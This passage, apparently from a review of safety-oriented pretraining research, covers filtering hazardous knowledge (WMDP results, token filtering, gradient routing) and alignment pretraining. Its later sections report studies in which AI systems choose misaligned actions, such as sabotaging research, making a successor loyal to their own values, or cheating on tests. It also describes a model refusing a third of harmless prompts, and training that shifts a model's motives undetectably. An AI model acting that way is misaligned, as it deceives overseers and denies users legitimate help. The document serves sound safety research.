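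To make the synthetic test documents, they had a version of Claude without refusal training answer WMDP questions for the harmful ones, and the ordinary version answer MMLU questions in chemistry and biology for the harmless ones. The researchers compared scorers by F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The prompted Sonnet scored 0.96 and the small fine-tuned model 0.94. If precision and recall were equal, 0.94 would mean that the small model missed 6% of harmful documents and that 6% of the documents it flagged were harmless.

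These scores are weak evidence of how well a filter will work on web data. The *Deep Ignorance* blocklist had an F1 of 0.73 on one test set and 0.61 on another, yet filtering with it produced the larger drop in WMDP score. Answers written by one family of models to questions from two different exams are probably much easier to tell apart than a virology lecture and a virology textbook.

The researchers scanned the corpus with the small fine-tuned model, then tried to improve on its results. Adding the list of names made no consistent difference, which suggests that the small model was already catching most of the documents the list would flag. Adding Sonnet as a second step made the results worse, even though Sonnet had scored highest in the test.

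Besides the mismatch between synthetic and real documents, Chen and colleagues suggest that harm may be too subtle to define in a prompt, while a fine-tuned model can learn the distinction from examples. There may also be a simpler explanation. If both scorers had to agree before a document was removed, the second step could only put documents back, and a judge that was too lenient about real web pages would have returned a lot of hazardous text to the corpus. That would explain why the filter stopped working, but not why the score rose above the unfiltered model's, which may be noise.

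The researchers also read samples of the flagged documents and judged them correctly flagged. This is a check on precision, not on recall.

### A fall of 33%, or of 2.9 points

For the main experiment, Chen and colleagues used the small fine-tuned scorer alone, and drew on a larger pool so that the filtered and unfiltered models had the same number of documents. At the threshold they selected, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with an uncertainty of 0.4 points on each. They report this as a 33% reduction, using a score that measures how much of the accuracy above chance survives:

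$$\text{relative score} = \frac{a_{\text{filtered}} - a_{\text{chance}}}{a_{\text{unfiltered}} - a_{\text{chance}}} = \frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{5.8}{8.7} \approx 0.67$$

The unfiltered model was 8.7 points above chance and filtering removed 2.9 of them, which is a third.

Subtracting chance is reasonable. Suppose that a model knows the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses blindly at the rest. Its accuracy is then $k + (1-k)/4$, and rearranging gives

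$$k = \frac{a - 0.25}{0.75}$$

By this reckoning the unfiltered model knew about 12 answers in 100 and the filtered model about 8. The relative score is simply the ratio of these two numbers. (The assumption of blind guessing is generous, given how much the options give away.)

The absolute change is still small, since the filtered model would get only about three more questions wrong out of 100. The 33% figure is also less certain than it looks, because it divides one small difference by another. If the quoted uncertainties are independent standard errors, it could easily be off by five or six percentage points. The researchers tried several thresholds and gave the headline figure for one of them, which may make the result look slightly better than it is.

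They found no significant drop on the harmless tests at this threshold, although the mathematics scores were noisy, rising at some thresholds and falling at others. They conclude that one can "effectively separate harmful from harmless data". But the filter leaves two thirds of the measured harmful knowledge in place, so the results support the more modest claim that a developer can remove some of it with little loss of harmless capabilities.

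### Why the two results differ in size

Applying Anthropic's formula to the *Deep Ignorance* scores brings the studies closer together.

| Filter and test | Unfiltered | Filtered | Points lost | Share of above-chance score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's filter, WMDP | 33.7% | 30.8% | 2.9 | 33% |
| Strong filter, all biology questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 12.9 | 46% |
| Weak filter, all biology questions | 52.8% | 41.2% | 11.6 | 42% |
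| Strong filter, without the 405 guessable questions | 43.2% | 34.7% | 8.5 | 47% |
| Weak filter, without the 405 guessable questions | 43.2% | 33.9% | 9.3 | 51% |
| Strong filter, cloze | 36.3% | 24.4% | 11.9 | all |
| Weak filter, cloze | 36.3% | 26.8% | 9.6 | 84% |

The strong filter lowered scores on ordinary multiple-choice questions by more than four times as many points as Anthropic's filter did. But Anthropic's unfiltered model scored so low that even a perfect filter could have lowered its score by only 8.7 points. As a share of the largest possible drop, the strong filter's effect was about 1.4 times as large as that of Anthropic's.

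The rest of the gap probably has several causes. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately erred toward filtering too much, and removed 8% to 9% of documents to exclude one subject. Chen and colleagues do not report how much they removed, but they targeted a narrower kind of text and chose a threshold that did not harm other capabilities.

The filters also differed in how closely they matched the test. Many of WMDP's biology questions were written from the same papers that supplied the *Deep Ignorance* blocklist, so that filter fit the test unusually well. A developer who wants to remove real weapons knowledge has no such list of source papers. Anthropic's scorer followed written rules about harmful CBRN content, whereas WMDP mostly covers less dangerous material. The scorer could have removed much of the truly dangerous text while leaving most of the answers to WMDP in the corpus. It could also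 have missed both, and the published scores are consistent with either case.

Training each group's models on data cleaned with the other group's filter would show how much each of these factors matters. Neither group has published such an experiment.

### From WMDP to real danger

WMDP deliberately avoids asking how to build a weapon, because Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, could not publish such questions. They asked instead about knowledge that leads up to building a weapon, is closely related to it or forms part of it. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the team removed whatever seemed too sensitive. The original release had 4,157 questions. The version that *ICCU* (2026) describes has 3,668, more than half of them on cybersecurity.

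Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with an attack, but that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows. They have some evidence that scores on the test also reflect knowledge of more dangerous material. They withheld 122 biology questions that they considered too sensitive to publish, and later tried them on two models before and after unlearning, a method that suppresses knowledge in a finished model. Each time, accuracy on the withheld questions was close to accuracy on the public ones. This is a useful check, but nobody has reported it for a model trained on filtered data. Filtering could leave different gaps in a model's knowledge, particularly if the filter's designers worked from the papers behind the public questions.

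Some questions do not test dangerous knowledge. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that 20 of 128 hand-rated cybersecurity questions were harmless. On such a set, a model that started at 58% and lost only the dangerous knowledge would end at about 30%, not 25%. If the biology questions have a similar flaw, some of what the filtered models kept may be harmless knowledge that filtering was not meant to remove.

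A larger problem is that these models were weak. The two unfiltered models scored 34% and 53%. On the biology questions, *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives 86.4% for Llama 4 Maverick and 86.3% for gpt-oss-120b, both open-weight models. A filter that takes a model from 53% to 40% might have a similar effect on one of these, or the larger model might work out the answers from related science. The experiments can't show which would happen, because neither group trained models at several sizes. A frontier corpus is also much larger. Reflection pretrained Beam on nearly 50 times as many tokens as the *Deep Ignorance* models. If the filter had the same recall and the corpus had the same proportion of hazardous text, nearly 50 times as many hazardous documents would get through.

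Neither study measures practical help. The *Deep Ignorance* models had no chat training and answered one question at a time, without tools or images. Someone trying to make a weapon would need help with planning and with experiments that go wrong, and a model that fails to recall a fact about a virus might still be quite good at diagnosing a contaminated cell culture. In *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026), Amazon uses WMDP to measure recall of hazardous knowledge and runs separate studies of whether people accomplish more with the model's help. The model answered about 82% of the WMDP biology questions correctly. Nobody has yet published a study of whether people accomplish more with an unfiltered model than with its filtered counterpart.

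## Removing tokens instead of documents, and what happens in larger models

A document filter has to keep or delete a whole document, even if only one paragraph is dangerous. Rathi and Radford filter individual tokens instead. One page in their data is about a hydroponic farm and mentions E. coli and salmonella in passing. A document filter would either delete all the information about growing vegetables or keep the mentions of pathogens. A token filter can remove the few words about disease and keep the rest.

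GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from occasional quotations in a corpus of English documents. A document filter that lets through stray sentences on a filtered topic may therefore leave the model with more knowledge of that topic than the filter's error rate suggests.

Rathi and Radford could not afford to train models large enough to show real ability with weapons, so they tried instead to remove medical knowledge and keep knowledge of biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages.

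### From token labels to a small classifier

Labelled tokens are harder to find than labelled documents. Rathi and Radford produced their token labels with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. They used an existing one for Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google. They had one language model describe what each feature responds to and another classify each description as medical or not. After they discarded the features with unreliable descriptions, 600 medical features remained.

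A token counted as medical if it activated at least two of these features at four standard deviations above the mean. The researchers then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated even one medical feature, and repeated this step until it added no new tokens. This is meant to catch whole phrases, such as "insert the catheter", rather than only the word "catheter".

Running a nine-billion-parameter model over an entire corpus would take too much compute, so the researchers trained a much smaller classifier on 8.2 million labelled tokens. It combines two language models, one reading left to right and the other right to left, because the words after "virus" may show whether the subject is medicine or computer security. A version with 61 million parameters in each direction scored an F1 of 0.880 on web pages, compared with 0.812 for ModernBERT-large, a general-purpose model with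 395 million parameters. The final classifier had 224 million parameters in each direction and scored 0.894.

Running this pair over every token adds about 8% to the compute for a 1.8-billion-parameter model, but only about 0.05% for a 300-billion-parameter model, by the earlier estimate of $fn/3N$.

### What the model does with a filtered token

The researchers tried two ways of using the labels. In the first, called loss masking, the text stays intact but the model gets no training signal for predicting the filtered tokens. The quantity to be maximised becomes

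$$\sum_t m_t \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $m_t$ is 0 for a filtered token and 1 for any other. The model still reads the filtered tokens as context for later ones, so it may learn something about them. The second method, removal, also replaces each filtered token with a placeholder. The model then never sees the medical words, but it has to learn from sentences with holes in them.

To compare token and document filtering fairly, Rathi and Radford trained models of 521 million parameters at many thresholds, filtering from 3% to 50% of all tokens. For the same loss on medical text, token filtering gave a lower loss on biology, which means it removed as much medical knowledge with less damage to a related science.

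Token filtering showed a similar advantage on exam questions in their largest models. The token-filtered models did worse than the document-filtered one on two of the three medical tests, and about as well on everything the filter was meant to spare. All the filtered models scored near chance on the third medical test. Biology scores fell slightly with token filtering, while scores in other subjects did not change noticeably.

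The models also answered consumer health questions in their own words, and another model graded the answers. Token filtering reduced correctness by a factor of ten or more. One filtered model wrote that bone cysts are "a type of bacteria". Others gave fluent but false advice, a harm to ordinary users that multiple-choice scores do not measure.

### The 7,000-fold slowdown

Rathi and Radford's best-known result is a "compute slowdown" of more than 7,000 for their largest models. The term has nothing to do with how fast a model runs. Suppose a filtered model trained with compute $C_f$ reaches a certain loss on medical text, and an unfiltered model would need only $C_u$ to reach the same loss. The slowdown is

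$$S = \frac{C_f}{C_u}$$

After token removal, the 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth.

These ratios make the differences look larger than they would in terms of loss. In an unfiltered model, loss falls roughly as a power of compute, $L = aC^{-\alpha}$, so a slowdown of $S$ means that filtering has multiplied the loss by $S^{\alpha}$. If $\alpha$ were 0.05 (an invented value), a slowdown of 30 would correspond to a loss 19% higher, and a slowdown of 7,000 to a loss 56% higher. Token removal would still do much better, but its increase in loss would be about three times as large, compared with a slowdown 233 times as large.

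The exact figure of 7,000 is also uncertain, because it seems to depend on extending the unfiltered models' curve below the sizes that the researchers tested. They increased data along with model size, so compute grew roughly with the square of the number of parameters, and the largest model used about 900 times as much compute as the smallest. An unfiltered model with one seven-thousandth of the largest model's compute would have about 22 million parameters, well below the smallest in the series.

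The slowdown grew with model size for both kinds of filtering. This does not mean that larger filtered models know less medicine. Suppose the filtered models' loss also follows a power law, but with a smaller exponent $\beta$. Setting the two losses equal gives

$$C_u \propto C_f^{\beta/\alpha}, \qquad S \propto C_f^{\,1-\beta/\alpha}$$

If $\beta$ is half of $\alpha$, using 100 times more compute makes the slowdown ten times larger. But the equivalent unfiltered model also uses ten times more compute than before, so the filtered model has still improved, though more slowly than it would have with the medical text.

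For safety, a filtered model's absolute ability usually matters more than this relative gap. Someone who wants help with a pathogen can get it from any model that is good enough, even if an unfiltered one would be much better.

### Refusing questions about a missing subject

Removing a subject from the training data could make it harder to teach the model to refuse questions about it, since the model might no longer recognise those questions. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests.

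The model trained with token removal refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. The model trained with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model learned to distinguish health questions from ordinary requests poorly, and refused both almost equally often, with slightly fewer refusals of ordinary requests.

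Their explanation is that the model only has to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. This fits a second test, in which they trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity. Classifiers trained on the filtered models separated medical from non-medical text almost as well as those trained on the unfiltered model, but were worse at separating neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore probably teach a filtered model to refuse the whole missing subject, but would have more trouble teaching it to refuse one part and discuss another.

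The result removes one objection to combining filtering with refusal training. It is weak evidence about hostile users, though, because the test used ordinary, undisguised health questions.

### How much bad labels matter

Even the final classifier disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on 11% of tokens. To see how much such errors matter, Rathi and Radford flipped some of its decisions at random and trained new models on the resulting data. The first added errors did the most harm, and later ones mattered less.

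A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold and removing much more text, including almost all the medical text. A large enough model can still learn the other subjects from what remains. As model size increased, up to 521 million parameters, the results did move closer to high loss on medical text and low loss on other text. But at any given size, more aggressive filtering also made the models worse at everything.

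Token classifiers had another advantage when good labels were scarce. The researchers trained a weak classifier of each type, used it to label new text, and trained a stronger classifier on those labels. The stronger token classifier did better than the weak one, but the stronger document classifier did worse than its weak counterpart. Token classifiers also did nearly as well when each token took the label of its whole sentence or document, although the resulting filters did somewhat worse as models grew.

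This is encouraging for filtering weapons knowledge, where detailed labels will be hard to get. But random label flips are a mild test, because a real classifier tends to miss the same kinds of text repeatedly, such as unusual formats or euphemisms, and could leave one part of the subject almost entirely unfiltered.

### Confining knowledge to parameters that can be deleted

Besides producing several versions of a model, gradient routing can make labelling errors less harmful. *Beyond Data Filtering* describes a version called selective gradient masking, in which the developer reserves a small part of each layer for the forget domain. Text labelled as dangerous updates only these reserved parameters. The developer switches them off for some of the text labelled as safe, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them. The remaining text, including any dangerous documents the labeller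 missed, trains the whole network. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

Knowledge from the missed documents mostly ends up in the reserved parameters instead of spreading through the network, apparently because those parameters have already specialised in the subject and so respond most to new text about it. The researchers call this absorption. They checked it by measuring how strongly unlabelled examples changed each group of parameters, and found that examples from the forget domain mainly changed the reserved ones.

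They also measured how much knowledge leaked out. A model with 64 million parameters learned from children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget domain. The labels missed 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens. After deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was

$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.7\%$$

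Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, whereas a data filter that misses the same text has 100% leakage by definition. However, these models are tiny, and Spanish is unusually easy to separate from English.

A harder test used a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the domain to forget. Gradient masking made the model worse at biology than filtering out biology articles did, and worse even than also filtering out medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The masked model's loss on those three related subjects was between the losses of the two filtered models. It needed about 5% to 6% more compute to reach the same general performance.

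The GRAM method that Anthropic and AE Studio tested extends this idea to several subjects at once. The full account, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), describes a less strict separation during training than Anthropic's summary suggests. In the main experiment, the shared parameters also learned from about half the batches of dual-use text. Raising this share improves the model's command of the dual-use subjects but leaves more of that knowledge behind after deletion.

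They measured the results with a "compute ratio", the fraction of its full training run that an ordinary model needed to reach the filtered model's loss. A ratio of 0.6 on virology means the filtered model predicts virology text as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through training.

GRAM's advantage over data filtering appeared when the researchers trained a model of 800 million parameters with half the labels hidden. Filtering treated the unlabelled text as harmless and ended with a ratio of 0.85 on the subjects it was meant to remove, while GRAM ended at 0.60. This is a strong result for gradient routing because data filtering is usually the standard for judging other removal methods. But the researchers hid the labels at random, and they ask what would happen if the errors followed a pattern.

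In Rathi and Radford's terms, a ratio of 0.60 would be a slowdown of about 1.7 times. The two measures are not directly comparable, because one compares points within a single training run and the other compares finished models of different sizes. The subjects and data also differ. Still, the gap between the results is a good reason not to treat a 7,000-fold slowdown as the typical effect of filtering.

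A simpler method did about as well as GRAM when the labels were complete. In this method, the developer trains a model on filtered data, freezes it, and trains a small add-on called a LoRA adapter for each dual-use subject. The adapters interfered with one another when the researchers switched them all on, but GRAM's modules did not. A developer who needs only one subject at a time and trusts the labels has less reason to accept GRAM's extra complexity.

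Roland and colleagues don't know whether later training, such as supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, would preserve the separation. This matters in practice because developers don't release frontier models straight from pretraining.

### Quality filters are a separate question

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) found that with enough compute, training on web text without any quality filtering can work best, which might seem to undercut all this. Developers normally discard most of the web before pretraining because much of it is repetitive, garbled or otherwise poor. The researchers compared a random sample of 670 million tokens of unfiltered web text with five filtered versions, which kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of it.

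Small models did better on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters did better on the unfiltered sample after many passes through it. The researchers then added documents whose words had been shuffled. With enough training, a 330-million-parameter model benefited even from most of these mixtures, presumably because it could still learn which words tend to appear together.

This does not make quality filters obsolete yet. The researchers trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on samples of up to 10 billion tokens. From the trend, they estimated that unfiltered text from a web corpus of 240 trillion tokens would outperform filtered text at about $10^{30}$ operations, some 2,000 times the $5 \times 10^{26}$ they give for the largest current pretraining runs. They expect filtering to remain important when compute is limited.

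None of the five filters targeted hazards, and the researchers measured success by how well models predicted general text. A quality filter fails if it removes text that would have taught the model something useful, whereas a hazard filter is meant to stop the model from learning what the removed text teaches. The finding that models can learn from almost any text is therefore compatible with removing some of it for safety, and helps explain why removal works.

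It also implies that harmless text a hazard filter removes by mistake may be more useful to a developer with plenty of compute than its apparent quality suggests. If large models can learn from scrambled documents, they may also learn from the fragments of dangerous text that a filter leaves behind. Scrambled words can probably teach a model that a substance has a certain property, but they are much less likely to teach it the order of steps in a protocol.

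### Will the trend continue?

Rathi and Radford worry that the effect of filtering could be "U-shaped", growing with model size and then shrinking. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from a few samples the filter missed or a few examples in the prompt.

The published evidence covers only the first part of such a curve. Rathi and Radford trained models only up to 1.8 billion parameters. Roland and colleagues compared data filtering, GRAM and LoRA in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, keeping virology and removing the other three subjects. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size for all three methods, although the researchers trained each of the two largest sizes only once. Their explanation is that a small model improves on any subject mostly by learning general language, which filtering leaves alone, whereas a larger model learns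 more that is specific to the subject.

A rough calculation shows how much the choice of filtering method matters. Suppose a developer spends $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations on a model and token filtering still gives a slowdown of 7,000. The model would then predict text on the missing subject about as well as an unfiltered model trained with $7 \times 10^{22}$ operations, roughly twice the compute of a *Deep Ignorance* model. With document filtering and a slowdown of 30, the equivalent would be $1.7 \times 10^{25}$ operations, more than 500 times the compute of a *Deep Ignorance* model. The token-filtered model would probably be a poor assistant for a weapons programme, but the document-filtered model might be a rather good one.

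Both estimates concern how well the model predicts text. They leave out the frontier model's much greater ability to reason from neighbouring subjects and to use documents it is given. Roland and colleagues caution in their summary that the widening gap is relative to an unfiltered model of the same size, and that bigger models are still better in absolute terms at the capabilities the developer tried to remove.

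Labelling may also become harder at the frontier. Rathi and Radford used labelling models far more capable than the ones they were training, but a developer building the most capable model has no better model to label its data. This may matter little for recognising a virology paper, but it could matter more for finding text that contributes to a dangerous skill without mentioning the subject, which Rathi and Radford's classifier was not designed to do.

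Rathi and Radford think filtering would still help even if very capable models could work out what they had not learned. While doing so, a model would produce written reasoning that gives a classifier more chances to notice what the user wanted. The argument is reasonable, but it applies only to hosted models.

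## Pretraining experiments that aim at behaviour, not knowledge

Filtering pretraining data can keep a model from learning virology, but it can hardly keep a model from learning about deception, since any model that can write a decent novel has learned how people deceive each other. To keep a model from deceiving its operators, developers have to change how it tends to behave, and the text they add may matter more for that than the text they remove.

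Pretraining text could affect behaviour because a language model learns to imitate the many kinds of writer and character in its corpus. Post-training then teaches it to answer as one of them, a helpful assistant, but the examples cover only some situations. In other situations, the model may behave as the corpus led it to expect an AI to behave, and in much fiction the AI turns on its makers. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports some evidence for this from Anthropic. In a fictional scenario that gave the AI a chance to sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI was not named Claude.

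### Text about AI systems that misbehave

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models of 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in their training text about AI. The baseline was the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model with a new midtraining stage. For a second model, a blocklist removed text about AI and text that portrayed other non-human intelligences as evil, which together made up 9.3% of the pretraining data. Two more models were trained on the unfiltered data plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of their tokens. One model's documents described AI systems that behaved well under temptation, and the other's described systems that gave in. Both sets were written as news articles, research papers, science fiction and other genres, and explained why the AI had rejected the alternative.

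The researchers then gave each model 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, meaning contrary to what the developers intend. In one scenario, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to its own values. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions, which came from articles and podcasts about AI safety. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents. These are the shares of misaligned answers before post-training:

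| Training data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples did far more than removing bad ones, and doing both worked about as well as adding good examples alone. Tice and colleagues suggest this is because the added documents show an AI considering a misaligned action and rejecting it, whereas the filtered model's training data contains few such choices.

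Random guessing between two options gives 50%, so the unfiltered model had only a slight preference for behaving well. The model with extra bad examples seems to have had no preference either way, although an average near 50% could also hide strong preferences that differ from question to question. The fall to 9% is a much clearer effect, but each of those questions had about 2,800 training documents describing an AI that made the right choice in a similar situation, so the training came close to giving the model the answers. The textbook questions partly address this concern, but the same language model wrote both sets of questions, so the aligned options may share a style that the models learned to recognise.

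All four models then received the same post-training, first on 2.15 million conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model whose pretraining included text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. The comparison somewhat favours pretraining, because the safety examples in post-training dealt mostly with toxic or dangerous requests and hardly at all with deception or power-seeking.

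The extra documents about misaligned AI did harm at first, but after post-training, the model trained on them did better than the unfiltered model. This is evidence against the simple form of the theory that stories about bad AI produce bad AI.

The good documents also lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by two to four points. When the documents were included throughout pretraining, scores on two tests of elementary science and everyday physics fell by 11 points each. Tice and colleagues did only one run per condition, so some of this may be noise. A developer may not need to include the documents throughout pretraining. When a small set of them was used in a short extra stage at the end, 15.2% of the model's answers were misaligned after post-training, compared with 13.2% when the documents were present throughout. If this holds for larger models, a developer could use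 the method to correct a model it has already pretrained.

### What removal does by itself

Experiments on image generators measure more cleanly how filtering alone affects behaviour. *No Safe Dose* trained the same generator on datasets with different shares of unsafe images. With the original share of 1.2%, classifiers judged 20.6% of the outputs unsafe. Removing every training image that the safety filter had flagged lowered this to 16.6%, a reduction of about a fifth.

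Nine tenths of the test prompts were attempts to obtain unsafe images, so these rates do not describe ordinary use. Filtering made the generator somewhat harder to abuse, but on the remaining prompts about 1% of outputs were flagged as unsafe whatever the training data. The researchers attributed that 1% to classifier error.

Part of the remaining problem came from the text encoder, a separate model that processes the generator's prompts and that other developers had already trained on web data. When the researchers replaced it with SafeCLIP, an encoder designed to be safer, the unsafe share fell from 16.6% to 9.6%. So a developer who filters its own data carefully can still inherit unsafe associations from a component that someone else trained.

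The researchers also conclude that the proportion of unsafe images matters, not the number. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to 20.6% unsafe outputs in a collection of 8 million and 26.2% in a collection of 1 million. But every model trained on the same total of

$$100{,}000 \text{ steps} \times 256 \text{ images} = 25.6 \text{ million}$$

image views, so with the smaller collection it saw each image about 26 times instead of three. The experiment rules out the number of distinct unsafe images as the cause. It does not rule out the number of times the model saw one.

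For text, removing bad examples can be counterproductive. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) describes models trained on corpora with increasing amounts of toxic text. Models trained on more of it produced more toxic text at first, but they were also better at recognising toxicity and their internal representation of it was less entangled with other concepts. Methods for reducing toxicity after pretraining then worked better on them, although too much toxic text could reverse the gain. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes the wider evidence as mixed, with harmful pretraining data sometimes improving the safety of the resulting system and sometimes reducing it.

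The likely explanation is that a developer can train a model away from a behaviour more precisely if the model has a clear concept of it. This would also explain why post-training worked so well on Tice and colleagues' model with extra bad examples. It is not an argument against filtering weapons knowledge, because there the developer wants the model to be ignorant and does not need it to recognise what it is avoiding. It also assumes that nobody else modifies the model afterwards. Someone who holds the weights could presumably use the same clear concept to make the model more toxic again.

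### Rewriting and labelling harmful text

If models benefit from seeing harmful text in some form, a developer could keep it and change how the model learns from it. Korbak and colleagues proposed one way in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). In conditional training, a scorer rates each piece of text and the developer puts a marker $c$ in front of it, one marker for acceptable text and another for the rest. The model then maximises

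$$\sum_t \log P_\theta(x_t \mid c, x_{<t})$$

and, once the model is in use, the developer always supplies the marker for acceptable text. Chen and colleagues' objection to such tags, that the model still learns the harmful material, matters less for toxicity, where the aim is only that the model should not produce such text by default.

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports that the method led to less toxic output than fine-tuning in models of around 100 million parameters. In Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), models that had the markers throughout pretraining always resisted adversarial prompts better than models that had them only for the last 330 million tokens, and usually better than models that had them only for the last 1.6 billion.

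Maini and colleagues combined labelling with several other measures in SafeLM, a model of 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful), using the higher of two scorers' ratings to miss less harmful text. A language model then rewrote risky pages with context and warnings. It turned one page, which offered a postcard of a 1920 lynching, into a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong. The most harmful material became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and articles that explain the moral lesson. The researchers also inserted a tag into harmful passages. When the model generates text, a search procedure avoids continuations likely to lead to the tag.

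The share of attacks that succeeded against SafeLM fell from 38.8% to 8.4%, with no loss on standard tests of ability. However, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) found in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* that SafeLM refused 33.2% of harmless prompts, about twice as many as their own models did. When they applied their own post-training to SafeLM's base model, it refused only 17.3% of harmless prompts, but more attacks succeeded. Some of SafeLM's resistance to attack therefore seems to come from refusing too much.

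Rewriting suits material like the lynching postcard, where the facts are worth knowing and the danger comes from how they are presented. It would do little for a weapons protocol, because a rewrite that kept the information would still be dangerous.

A warning label at the top of a document changes the context in which the model predicts the text, but training still adjusts the weights to make every sentence below it more probable. The training objective doesn't guarantee that the model will keep what it learns under the warning separate from what it does elsewhere. The tag in SafeLM also depends on the search procedure at inference time, which someone running their own copy of the model can leave out.

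Results from Minder and colleagues suggest that the form of the commentary matters a great deal. They inserted a short reflection into about 10% of their pretraining documents, some harmful and some harmless. Each reflection was based on a written constitution and written in the first person, as the assistant they wanted. This made a 3-billion-parameter model more resistant to jailbreaks and more obedient to the constitution. On moral dilemmas that the training had not covered, the model made the risky choice 18 percentage points less often than one trained without reflections. It also did better than a model that learned nothing from the harmful documents.

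Rewriting the reflections in the third person almost eliminated the benefit to constitution-following in models of 1.7 billion parameters, although resistance to jailbreaks still improved slightly. Commentary on a text apparently does little for a model's values unless the model learns it as the opinion of the character it will later play. This is only indirect evidence about warning labels, because the test measured the models' values and not how much harmful content they had absorbed.

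Adding reflections only at the end of pretraining was enough to produce jailbreak resistance but did not improve the model's choices on the dilemmas. Tice and colleagues had found late insertion nearly as effective as early insertion. The results may differ because their documents closely resembled their test questions, so late exposure was enough, whereas the dilemmas required the model to apply values to unfamiliar situations.

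In both studies, though, the evidence about values comes from models choosing between fixed options. Minder and colleagues compared the probabilities their models assigned to each option, because models this small often hedge or refuse when they answer freely. A model's choices on a questionnaire may differ from what it does when given tools and a long task.

The improvements were also easy to damage. Further training on chemistry teaching material raised the success rate of direct harmful requests from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. Mixing in safety examples, equal in number to 5% of the chemistry examples, brought the rate back to about 2%.

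### Larger models and more realistic tests

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tests Tice and colleagues' documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AI, another on the same amount about misaligned AI, and a third on neither. They then trained all three with reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, and left out safety training because it could have confounded the comparison.

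On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the copies scored in the expected order, though closer together than in the original study. In conversation, that order mostly did not hold. The copy trained on text about good AI and the copy trained on text about misaligned AI scored about the same on all but two of the tests. On one of those two, which measures concern for human well-being, the copy trained on text about misaligned AI did better. Both copies scored at least as well as the third. Tests in which the model acts as an agent, such as coding problems it could pass only by cheating, showed no significant difference on average.

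OpenAI suggests that the documents may work by making alignment more salient to the model, whether the AI in them behaves well or badly. This explanation fits the strange result that Tice and colleagues found after post-training. It also implies that the documents' large effects on answers to two-choice questions are poor evidence of how a model will behave as an agent, although other documents, or more of them, might work better.

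Even when documents instil a motive, later training can override it. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) showed that models with identical fine-tuning can adopt different values if they are first trained on documents about different specifications of how they should behave. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested the limits of this effect in models of up to about 110 billion parameters. The models had to choose ships for trading runs, either by maximising profit or by following a charter of seven rules.

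The largest model was trained first on 190 million tokens of documents that included text about the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which the more profitable ship was also the one the charter favoured. When profit and the charter later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones in which the more profitable ship broke the charter but was still the right answer, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

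The other 98% of the examples fitted both motives equally well, so only the 164 indicated which motive the model should act on. A developer's post-training data could easily contain a few such examples by accident, such as tasks in which cutting a corner earned a higher reward. Ordinary questions would not reveal the change, because the model's answers still showed knowledge of the charter and still expressed a preference for following rules over making money. Any study that measures behaviour by asking the model about it therefore has a serious problem.

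When the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five of the seven rules, training on documents about the charter raised the largest model's compliance with the other two from 19% to 53%. The gain was smaller when the documents described those two rules without showing a model following them. This is discouraging for the use of documents to teach behaviour that is hard to demonstrate.

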